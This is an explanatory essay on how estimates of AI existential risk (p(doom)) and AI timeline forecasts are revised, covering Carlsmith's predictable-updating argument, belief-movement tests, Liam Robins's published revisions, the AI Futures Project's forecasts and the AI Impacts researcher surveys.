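Shapira conceded much of this but defended the question. If everyone put the risk somewhere between 10% and 90%, he wrote, it wouldn't be worth debating whether it was 30% or 70%. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range, and some give figures like 0.1%. His example was a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who said more than 90%, and the policy writer Dean Ball, who said less than 0.1%. Shapira thought their disagreement about policy made much more sense once the audience had heard those numbers. He considered the answer important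 even though it may carry only about one bit of information, the amount in a yes or no.

That is a fair defence of asking the question at the start of a debate. A difference as large as the one between Tegmark and Ball would remain even if they meant quite different things by doom. The defence is weaker when the aim is to track change. All of Hinton's figures since June 2024 lie between 10% and 90%, so by Shapira's standard he gave the same answer every time. A coarse measure can also mislead when someone appears to cross the boundary. Smith went from 0.1% to 10%, but the two figures were for different events. A vague number can't show that one person's view has changed unless the event and the deadline stay the same.

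### A badge and a headline

People also use p(doom) to show where they belong. Marcus attended a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area where the icebreaker was to give your name and your p(doom). King called the term a shibboleth, a word that marks its user as a member of a group, and complained that some people use a high number as a signal to other members. People in such a setting may have reason to adjust their answer towards what the group expects. Someone who changes jobs or friends could then give a different number without learning anything new about AI.

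Percentages are easy for the press to quote, but they can make statements about different things look comparable. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* lists Hinton's 10%, more than 10% from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Yudkowsky's near-certainty as "different numbers on the same claim". But Hinton and Hubinger were talking about the death of all humans within a decade, Amodei about civilisational catastrophe, and Yudkowsky about what would follow if somebody built superhuman AI with present methods. Press reports can also attribute the same figure to different people. 凤凰网 credited the prediction of more than 10% to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, whereas International Business Times Australia quotes Hubinger making it in a reply to Coxon.

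In autumn 2026 Hinton and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, quarrelled over Hinton's estimate. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," Huang said, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton had himself called such estimates wild guesses, so he could agree with part of that. Their estimates also did not clearly conflict, because Huang put the chance that AI would destroy the world by 2030 at 0%, while Hinton's 10–20% had no deadline.

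Hinton has reasons to keep repeating 10–20% that have nothing to do with whether his beliefs have changed. The figure is so well known that Huang could present a drop to 5% as a retreat, and newspapers would report a rise to 30% as a new alarm. Hinton also sees himself as a spokesman, and says in Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* that he has a duty to use his reputation for this cause. None of this means that he is insincere, and in 2024 he volunteered that his own estimate was higher than the one he usually gave.

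## How far a reasonable estimate should move: Joe Carlsmith and others who revise in public

In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied AI risk for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated a 5% chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Soon after publishing the report, he decided that his estimate was too low and raised it to above 10%.

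Carlsmith traces the change to a conflict between two numbers in his report. Besides the 5% chance of catastrophe, he had given a 65% chance that by 2070 somebody would build highly capable AI that plans and acts on its own. If a catastrophe requires such systems, the 5% implies only about an 8% chance once they exist (5 divided by 65). He tried to imagine facing a machine that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion while feeling 92% sure that things would turn out fine, and he expected to be much more frightened than that.

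In 2023 Joe Carlsmith wrote an essay about predictable updating, which means changing one's mind in a way one could have foreseen. The essay offers a standard for how far a person's estimate ought to move, which the cases of Marcus, Smith and Hinton lack.

### Why meeting a new model changes the feeling

Carlsmith begins with a pattern he had seen in others and in himself. A company releases a more capable model, people try it, and many who were not worried about AI become worried. This makes sense if the model surprised them, but less sense if they already expected AI to improve about that fast.

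Carlsmith's explanation is that a person can accept a claim intellectually while still expecting, at a gut level, that life will go on as usual. Nuclear war made him think of burning cities and starvation. When he tried to picture an AI catastrophe, he thought of nano-bots, which he could not picture well, and a colleague he asked for help suggested "whirling knives". So the danger felt unreal to him even while he was working on it. Then he used the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 and reacted at a gut level as if he had learned something new, although he had expected language models to improve quickly.

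In one of Carlsmith's examples of this mistake, a friend remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and Carlsmith agreed. Some months later he saw a paper in which 25 AI characters in a simulated town organised a Valentine's Day party, and he immediately felt more inclined to think that he might be living in a simulation himself. But if asked a year earlier, he would have said he would very probably see such a paper one day, so he learned almost nothing from seeing it.

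Gut reactions can still be worth heeding. Carlsmith gives the analogy of a recruit who knows that soldiers die in trenches but understands this differently once he is in one. Carlsmith generally trusts the later judgement more, because the later self has seen more. He makes an exception for someone with a phobia of flying who knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they board. That person should not raise the estimate in advance, because the future fear will not be evidence about the safety of flying. He also admits that people sometimes react less than they expected to, because even an astonishing machine soon becomes an ordinary part of life.

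The essay does not settle whether fear of a frontier model is more like the soldier's fear or the nervous flyer's, which is a matter of judgement. Most of its evidence is Carlsmith's memory of his own reactions, and people can misremember how their reactions changed. The 5% and the 65% are in print, however, so readers can see that they fit together badly without relying on his memory.

### Today's estimate and tomorrow's

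The standard comes from elementary probability. Suppose that a person is about to learn which of several things is true. Their credence now has to be the average of the credences they would hold after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely each piece is:

credence today = sum over all possible news of P(news) × credence after that news

Carlsmith illustrates this with GPT-6, which in 2023 was only a name for a future model. Someone might think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly clever, and that their p(doom) will be 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their p(doom) today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

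The same person, asked for a number without working through this, might say 10% on instinct. Or they might work through it but underrate how alarming the model will seem, guessing 20% for the frightening case and so 18% overall. When the model arrives, they jump to 50% because they had misjudged what they would think when it happened. The arrival itself cannot justify such a jump, since they had thought it 80% likely all along.

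Someone who expects to put the chance of doom at 20% after seeing a frightening GPT-6, but would actually put it at 50%, will accept bad bets. Carlsmith imagines a ticket that pays $100 if doom comes. Today, this person will agree to sell the ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be frightening, because they expect it to be worth only $20 to them then. When GPT-6 does frighten them, the ticket seems worth $50, and they have to sell it for $30. Nobody could collect on this particular bet, but the loss shows that their beliefs before and after seeing GPT-6 conflict.

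The rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. Suppose a person's credence is 1%, and let q be the chance that it ever reaches 10%. If we track their credence until it first reaches 10%, or to the end if it never does, the final value is at least 10% with probability q and at least zero otherwise. The average final value has to equal today's 1%, so q × 10% cannot exceed 1%, and q cannot exceed one in ten. In general, nobody should give more than a 1/x chance to their credence ever growing x times as large. In 2021, Carlsmith should have thought his own step from 5% to above 10% was less than 50% likely, so making it does not count much against him. If Noah Smith's 0.1% and 10% had been about the same event, he should have given that rise at most a 1% chance beforehand.

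The limit is strict for very low estimates. Carlsmith uses the example of David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of AI risk, who had estimated the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. (Thorstad came to think even this too high, and doubts that such estimates make sense at all.) Anyone with that estimate should see at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. So if an impressive new model would raise their estimate to 1%, they must have thought such a model almost impossible. People who expected the model and thought the rest of the argument for doom was silly can't consistently become a little worried when they see it. The limit also applies to very high estimates. Someone 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

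All of this assumes a person who has already thought through everything they know, which real people haven't. In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone is pestered for the probability that the next US president will be a potato, says one in 10<sup>50</sup>, then a second later prefers one in 10<sup>40</sup>. Their credence has grown ten-billion-fold without any new evidence, and it would be absurd to treat the change as meaningful. Carlsmith also reports that his own worry varies from day to day. Katja Grace suggested to him that people may be able to hold only some of the evidence in mind at a time, so that they give different numbers depending on which considerations they are thinking about.

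Carlsmith therefore uses the rule to check an estimate in advance, and warns against using it afterwards to limit a revision. A sceptic who starts to find the evidence alarming might be tempted to move only a little, because a big move would make their earlier estimate look foolish. If the earlier estimate was wrong, Carlsmith thinks they should say so and move all the way to the new one.

### When the direction is predictable

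The rule requires only that the possible rises and falls in an estimate cancel out on average. A forecaster can still predict which way their estimate will probably move, though people often mistakenly think the rule forbids this. Suppose someone is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result in the newspaper. They should be 99% sure that their confidence will rise by one point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

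People should usually expect new evidence to strengthen what they already believe. Someone who thinks AI doom is unlikely should generally expect to become less worried as reassuring evidence comes in. If they keep becoming more worried, something may be wrong with their estimates. There are exceptions, including one that is important for AI.

In Grace's example, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, and you can't tell its size until you reach it. Your chance of dying is therefore 8%. You will probably see no sign after the first mile, and your chance of dying will then be 10%. So you can predict that you will probably become more worried about dying, even though you expect to survive. The one-in-five chance of seeing the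 sign, which would lower your estimate to zero, balances the likely rise.

Many moderate views about AI resemble this. A researcher may think that superhuman AI will probably arrive and probably turn out fine, but that nobody will know whether it will turn out fine until late. If AI progress doesn't stall, this researcher should grow steadily more worried as the years pass. But the rise is limited. With Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, certainty that the advanced systems were coming would have raised his estimate from 5% to about 8%. To get above 10%, he also had to change his view of how dangerous they would be.

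The exception can also serve as an excuse. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried researcher say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for being worried, but only theoretical arguments for being less worried. Under that rule, observations can only make him more worried. But an experiment that couldn't reassure him whatever its result shouldn't be able to alarm him either.

### Measuring how much someone moves

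The limit on large rises cannot be used to judge many smaller changes. Economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a test that covers both. It requires only the series of probabilities a person gave for one event, and the tester need not know what evidence the person saw or what it should have meant.

The test compares two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, meaning someone who revises probabilities exactly as the rule above demands, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

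expected sum of (change in p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

If p is the old probability and p′ the new one, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). The first factor is fixed before the news comes, and the second averages zero because today's probability is the expected value of tomorrow's. The product therefore averages zero, which proves that the squared change and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average.

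Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a person who watches two coin tosses and states the chance of two heads. That chance starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero, and movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, and movement is 5/16. Each happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

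Someone who starts at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If they will eventually learn the answer, their expected movement over their lifetime is also 0.09. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, so a change of ten percentage points counts as 0.01, and nine of them add up to 0.09. So do 900 changes of one point, because squaring makes a single jump count for much more than the same distance in small steps.

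This seems generous, and it means a few changes of ten points are no sign of irrationality. But total movement can't identify every odd series. One reader of Carlsmith's essay considered a person who goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times. The total movement is 0.2, not far above the 0.16 expected from a start at 20%. Yet a Bayesian at 20% has at most a two-in-three chance of reaching 30%, and from there at most a seven-in-eight chance of returning to 20%, so the chance of ten round trips is below half a percent. Someone who expects to alternate between two moods about AI for the next year therefore has a problem, even though their total movement may look almost normal.

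Judging one person by this test is difficult. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for someone who starts at 50%, movement above 5 would be a reason to reject rationality with 95% confidence, and a more careful calculation lowers this threshold to 2.69. Expected movement is only 0.25, so the person would still have to move more than ten times as much as expected. The test can never show that a single person moved too little, because an expert who says 10% for twenty years may be ignoring the evidence or may not have seen any that mattered.

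The test is more useful for averages. In a 2019 draft, Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, so excess movement seems to be partly a trait of the person. In a large sports betting market, by contrast, movement almost equaled the fall in uncertainty once the economists removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

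Applying this to p(doom) raises two difficulties. The first is that random error in the answers adds movement. According to the same draft, small errors and ordinary rounding make little difference, but large errors can bias the result upwards, and people who round to 5%, 10% or 20% make rather large errors. The second, more serious difficulty is that everyone who gives a p(doom) is forecasting the same event in the same world, whereas the forecasters faced hundreds of separate events, on which surprises in different directions could cancel out. One surprising year can raise a thousand p(doom) estimates together, and averaging them will not remove the effect of that surprise.

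### From 3.38% to 17.42%

Liam Robins, the forum contributor whose p(doom) went from 3.38% to 17.42%, was studying mathematics at George Washington University when he published the first figure. His case is unusually easy to check because he shows his arithmetic.

Robins (2025) published *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* on June 12, 2025. By June 23 he had changed the figure in the post and its title to 3.38%, according to the show notes for Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. He then raised his estimate to 8% while debating it with Shapira. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, published on August 6, 2026, compares the new figure with 3.38% and doesn't mention the 8%.

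| Estimate | From his own arguments | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | 30.6% | Multiplied by 0.09 | 2.76% |
| By June 23, 2025 | 37.5% | Multiplied by 0.09 | 3.38% |
| End of the debate, 2025 | About 38% | Multiplied by about 0.22 | 8% |
| August 6, 2026 | 42.2% | 60% weight on superforecasters, who say 0.88% | 17.42% |

The change from 3.38% to 17.42% is 14.04 points, which squared gives a movement of 0.020. Starting at 3.38%, his expected movement over a lifetime was 0.033. He made about three fifths of that movement in 14 months, which is a lot but well within what a reasonable person might do. The limit on large rises is stricter. In June 2025 he should have given at most a 19% chance (3.38 divided by 17.42) to ever reaching 17.42%, or 16% if one starts from the 2.76%. A rise that unlikely is worth noticing, but people experience equally unlikely things all the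 time.

The 8% estimate also affects the result. If he went from 3.38% to 8% and then to 17.42%, the movement was only 0.011, because two smaller steps count for less than one large step covering the same distance. Anyone measuring movement therefore needs every estimate, including those that don't appear in a title.

His table also shows how little of the rise came from news about AI. Robins had lowered his own estimate by multiplying it by three factors, because earlier predictions of doom had failed, superforecasters thought the risk was low, and AI developers and officials did not seem alarmed. In 2026 he decided that this had been completely wrong, so he dropped the first and third adjustments and replaced the second with a weighted average. Changes in his own arguments would have raised his estimate from 3.38% to 3.8% under the old method, or from 15.5% to 17.4% under the new one. They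 therefore account for about half a point to two points of the 14-point rise, depending on whether one counts the change in arguments or the change in method first.

Robins made some of the changes to his method in response to events. He had treated the silence of industry insiders as reassuring, but by 2026 many of them had spoken up. He also trusted superforecasters less after AI achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which they had given only a 2.3% chance. But his objection to comparing Nobel laureates with end-times prophets would have been just as valid in 2025.

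Robins's first method had another error, which he does not mention. He called his adjustments Bayes factors, which multiply the odds, as in the example of Ana and Ben, but he multiplied the probability instead. Applied correctly, his factors would have turned 37.5% into about 5.1%. This happens to be close to the 5% he gave Shapira as his gut feeling, which he said had not changed throughout the debate. Carlsmith describes gut feelings that shift abruptly while explicit beliefs stay the same. Robins's calculated figure instead rose from 3% to 8% in about an hour, while his gut feeling did not change.

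Strictly, the test applies only to estimates of one fixed statement, and the two posts may be about slightly different statements. The first ends with the chance that AI would doom humanity by 2040. The second gives the average of Robins's own estimate and the superforecasters' figure for 2050, which is for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

Finally, Robins is not a random example. If many independent people in his position held well-calibrated estimates of 3.38% on different questions, then for each one whose estimate rose to 17.42%, at least four should see theirs fall towards zero. Most of those others wouldn't bother to write that their p(doom) is now, say, 1.9%, and fewer people would read it if they did. Large changes are therefore overrepresented among public revisions of p(doom), so we can't infer from them how much experts in general have moved.

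### A deadline that moves with the calendar

The rule also fails if the deadline changes between two estimates, as it does whenever a question asks about "the next ten years". In January 2026 the question covers 2026 through 2035. A year later it covers 2027 through 2036, dropping a year that has passed safely and adding a later one.

Suppose someone thinks AI poses no existential danger before 2032 and a 2% risk in each year from 2032 on. Asked in January 2026 about the risk over the next ten years, they should say 7.8%, because four of those years are dangerous. Asked again about the next ten years, they should say 9.6% in January 2027 and 14.9% in January 2030. Their worry appears to nearly double in four years, even though they have learned nothing new and haven't changed their mind.

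Suppose someone expects the danger to begin in 2032. Asked each January about the next ten years, they would give a rising number as more dangerous years came within that period. Asked about the period up to a fixed deadline, they would give the same number each January until 2032, then lower numbers as each dangerous year passed. A person who thinks the risk is 1% in every year, starting now, would always answer the ten-year question with 9.6%. Asked about the period through 2050, they should say about 21% in January 2027 and about 13% in January 2037, if nothing has gone wrong by then. The rising, steady and falling answers look like growing alarm, settled opinion and growing calm, but neither person has changed their view of the risk.

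### Forecasts of dates

Some people who follow AI closely publicly revise their predicted dates for AI milestones more often than their probability of doom. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, regularly publishes updated forecasts and lists what changed. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

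In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after mid-2028. Part of the change came from new data on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Another part came from a change in his own assumption about the tasks an automated coder would need to handle, which he shortened from three years of a skilled person's work to one.

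If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would triple in a little over six months, so requiring tasks only a third as long would bring the date forward by about six months, out of a total shift of roughly a year and a half. The group's model also allows the doubling to speed up, so the true share may differ. But readers can see that the shift has two parts and ask about each, which they cannot do with a bare "10 to 20%".

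The summer 2026 update moved the dates only slightly, even though the group had changed its method considerably. The group now also extrapolates AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In the simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo assumes that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain is the speed-up minus one, so it has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

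Those inputs leave room for judgement. Surveys of employees at Anthropic suggested that the gain was doubling every two months, and the authors lengthened this to about three and a half because the company's newest model was ahead of its long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five, partly out of deference to two researchers whose judgement he respects. With three and a half months, his answer would have been 15 months instead of 21. He was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same person chose the inputs for all three, and the authors concede that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

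The summer update also made the question clearer. The forecasters now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Before the update, they had not agreed on whether they were assuming this. A government decision to slow AI should therefore have changed the old forecasts of anyone who had taken politics into account, but it would not change the new ones.

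On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved in the other direction, becoming later between August 2025 and July 2026. Its forecasters were answering a different question, about when a single system could pass a particular set of tests, including a Turing test and playing an old video game. Participants also come and go, so changes in who was forecasting could have contributed to the shift.

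Even when the same people answer the same question, their median date for an event tends to move later as time passes without it. If forecasters think there is a constant 20% chance each year, the median is always about three years away. After eleven months without the event, the median date will be eleven months later, even though nobody has become more sceptical about AI. Kokotajlo's date moved earlier despite this effect, so his new data and assumptions must have more than offset it.

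Changes in a forecast date are also much harder to judge than changes in a probability. Augenblick and Rabin prove that there is no limit on how much a rational person's expected value can move around unless we know how uncertain the person is. A five-year swing is odd for someone who was sure of the date to within months, but ordinary for someone who thought it could be anywhere in the century.

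### Whether one revision predicts the next

Another test is whether earlier revisions predict later ones. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, started from the idea that a forecast should already contain all the information available when the forecaster makes it, so revisions should not be correlated with earlier revisions. If a forecaster brings a date forward by six months in April, and an observer can count on them to bring it forward again in July, the forecaster should have moved it further in April.

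Nordhaus applied this to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of his 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated, meaning that one revision tended to be followed by another in the same direction. The forecasters seem to have taken in news too slowly. An expert who fears looking erratic might naturally do the same, going from 5% to 8% and then to 12% when the evidence already justified 12%.

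The result can be consistent with the excess movement among the geopolitical forecasters, though the two seem to conflict. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If people who follow AI do the same, they would change their estimates too much after each week's announcements and too little after decisive events.

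A handful of revisions can't show whether any one expert does this. Kokotajlo's two revisions of 2026 went in the same direction, but two independent revisions would do so about half the time. When few forecasts of each event are available, *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) proposes pooling them across events to get a more powerful test. The test also has to allow for someone who grows a little more worried every year because AI keeps advancing. The resulting run of small rises is consistent with the rule as long as there was a real chance of a large fall that did not occur.

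The forecast dates don't measure worry. The AI Futures forecasts estimate when a company could do without its programmers, and give no probability that anyone will be harmed as a result. A forecast of mid-2028 will worry someone who thinks society needs time to prepare more than a forecast of late 2029 would, but someone who hopes automated coders will help make AI safe may welcome the earlier date. Robins became surer in 2026 that AI progress would continue, but in the same post he raised the chance that people would stop a rogue AI in time from 20% to 30%, because the past year's incidents had made companies and officials pay attention.

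## The same questions to new samples: the AI Impacts surveys, 2016 to 2024

The longest record of what AI researchers in general think, including those who don't announce a p(doom), comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The project asked researchers who had published AI papers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to its main question about human extinction rose from 5% to 10%, while the average rose by about two percentage points.

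### How the survey works

AI Impacts selects people to invite based on where they publish. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and invited about 20,000 people. In *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the method, Grace explains that the 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people would not decide whether to take part based on their views on risk. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and sent several reminders to those who did not reply.

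Most questions go to only a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so that answers to different wordings can be compared. One group estimates the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second group gets a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and a third gets the first version limited to the next 100 years. Everyone estimates the chance that advanced AI turns out "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Of these four questions, the 2016 survey included only the last.

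The survey also asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. The "50% date" is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

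Almost all the questions in the 2023 survey were identical to those in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so changes in wording can explain little of the movement in answers between rounds. Changes in who answers could explain more, because each round surveys a new sample (a repeated cross-section).

### The four rounds

| Fielded | Venues | Answers analysed | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | Median, general extinction question |
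|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | About 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

AI Impacts published the results of the fourth round only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. The most detailed press account, by the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

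Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% on the general extinction question. SMARTmania's Czech report, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives a mean of 18% and the same median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* also gives a median of 10%, and reports that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter 25% or more. For 2023, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, from 1,321 answers.

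### Why the median doubled

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. It can jump when people prefer round numbers, a habit that survey researchers call heaping. Few people say 7%, so if the middle of the group lies between those who say 5% and those who say 10%, a small change in the answers can move the median from one number to the other.

Suppose ten researchers would give these answers, in percent:

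0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 25, 80

In the first year, one of the two people who would say 10% is too busy to reply. The median of the remaining nine answers is 5% and the mean is 16.4%. The next year that person replies, but one of the two who would say 5% doesn't. The median is now 10% and the mean is 17.0%. The median has doubled, although nobody has changed their mind. Conversely, if the person who said 80% changed their mind and said 10%, the mean of all ten would fall from 15.8% to 8.8%, but the median would stay the same.

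The real survey was close to such a threshold. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% across all three versions of the extinction question, according to Portfolio. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% on the general version must have been below half, because the median was 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that this share ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% across the questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. The share may therefore have risen by as little as one or two percentage points, and probably by no more than about 13.

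Medians of both 5% and 10% have also appeared within a single round. In both 2022 and 2023, the question about losing control of AI had a median of 10%, while the general question had a median of 5%, even though extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind. Random parts of the same sample answered the two questions in the same weeks, and their medians differed by as much as the medians of 2023 and 2024. All eight medians that Grace lists from the first three rounds are either 5% or 10%.

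The rise in the mean is a better guide to how much opinion changed, but much of it could be due to chance. If the answers have a standard deviation of about 23 points, and about half of the 2024 respondents were asked the general question, as in 2023, the standard error of the difference in means is about one point. The mean rose by 2.1 points, and sampling error alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty.

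Other answers from the fourth round don't suggest sudden alarm either. The share of respondents who thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern was 83%, compared with 86% in 2023. For the manipulation of public opinion, the share was 77%, compared with 79%. However, Portfolio reports that the share who would be most optimistic if AI progress were "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, still a small minority. Equal shares preferred faster and slower progress, at 34% each.

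A median can also stay the same while attitudes change. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, but the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% to 69% between those years, and had reached 72% by the fourth round. Much of the change in researchers' attitude to safety had happened before 2022, but someone who followed only the extinction figures would conclude that they grew worried in 2024.

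### Different people in each round

The people working in the field change between surveys. Half of the respondents in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, which means many of them could not have taken the 2016 survey as AI researchers.

In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, including people who had answered in 2016. The full group gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Those contacted for the first time held similar views to the 2016 respondents, so such newcomers don't seem to have shifted the average by then. But Zhang's survey used a slightly different definition of human-level machine intelligence, which covered "every or almost every" task, and it ended before the large changes of 2022 to 2024.

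The 13-year drop in the HLMI date in 2023 coincided with an increase from two venues to six, but Grace and colleagues looked for an effect of this change and found no notable difference in opinion. The response rate also hardly changed, from about 17% to 15%. The fourteen months between the two rounds included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk. A change of belief is the most plausible explanation for most of the drop, though the survey can't show which event caused it.

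The fall in the response rate could explain the changes since 2023, but the number of venues can't, because it stayed at six in 2024. If about the same number of people received invitations and the rate fell from 15% to 10%, the number of respondents fell by a third. Suppose that 45% of the 2023 respondents, a figure within the reported range, put the risk at 10% or more. If 33% of the third who stopped answering had held that view, the share among the rest would have been 51%, the 2024 figure. Those who stopped would have to be less worried than those who continued, but not dramatically so. There is no evidence that this happened, and the example only shows that it would have been enough to produce the change.

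Data cleaning might also have had some effect. AI Impacts removed 472 of the 2,052 answers in the fourth round because they came from people it should not have invited. If earlier samples also included such people and nobody removed them, the 2023 and 2024 figures come from slightly different populations.

The effect of employment at the leading AI companies is harder to guess. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks staff at these companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less than they used to at the surveyed venues. If these researchers expect HLMI earlier than academics do, having fewer of them in the sample should have moved the date later, and the true shift was larger than five years. Having fewer of them could have either raised or lowered the extinction answers. Someone at a leading company may have seen more alarming systems than an academic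 has, but may also believe that their employer's precautions work, or prefer not to say otherwise.

Some differences between groups are known well enough to estimate how much a change in the sample's makeup could move the results. In the 2023 survey, respondents who did their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. If their share of the sample rose by 20 percentage points, the overall date would move roughly two years earlier. A five-year shift would require a rise of about 45 points. A change in where respondents studied could therefore explain some of the shift since 2023, but hardly all of it.

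Analysts can also change a result after the answers are collected. The date from the 2022 round was first reported as 2059, but Grace and colleagues later gave it as 2060 because of small changes to the code and better data cleaning. In December 2024, AI Impacts published Ben Weinstein-Raun's reanalysis of the 2023 round, with new charts and openly available code. It would be sensible to run every round through the same version of the code before reading much into a shift of a few years.

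### Grace's defence on non-response

The usual criticism of the survey is that worried researchers are more likely to take it. Grace (2024) summarised the third round in a forum post, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, and one reader objected in the comments that many AI researchers don't seem concerned about the risks and may never have opened the survey. The response rate was 15%, so such a bias could be large.

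Grace has several replies. The invitation doesn't mention risk, so most people can't decide whether to take part on that basis. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering, but they see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. About 95% of the people who answered anything in 2023 finished the survey. In 2022 she also tried invitations with different institutional logos, which made no systematic difference to the response rate. One was the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its concern about AI. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups they checked took part at similar rates.

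Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia also responded less often and tended to give higher risk estimates, so their lower response rate would make the survey understate worry in the field.

Her best evidence comes from people with little interest in the subject. The survey asks how much respondents have thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" had discussed it a few times at most, and were unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote their opinion. Their median was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, so roughly 10% at most work on AI safety.

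This makes it very unlikely that AI safety enthusiasts produced the 5% median by responding in disproportionate numbers. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because heaping can hide differences between groups just as it can exaggerate changes between years. Two groups could both have a median of 5% even if 30% of one and 48% of the other gave a probability of at least 10%. Comparing the means or the whole distributions would be more convincing.

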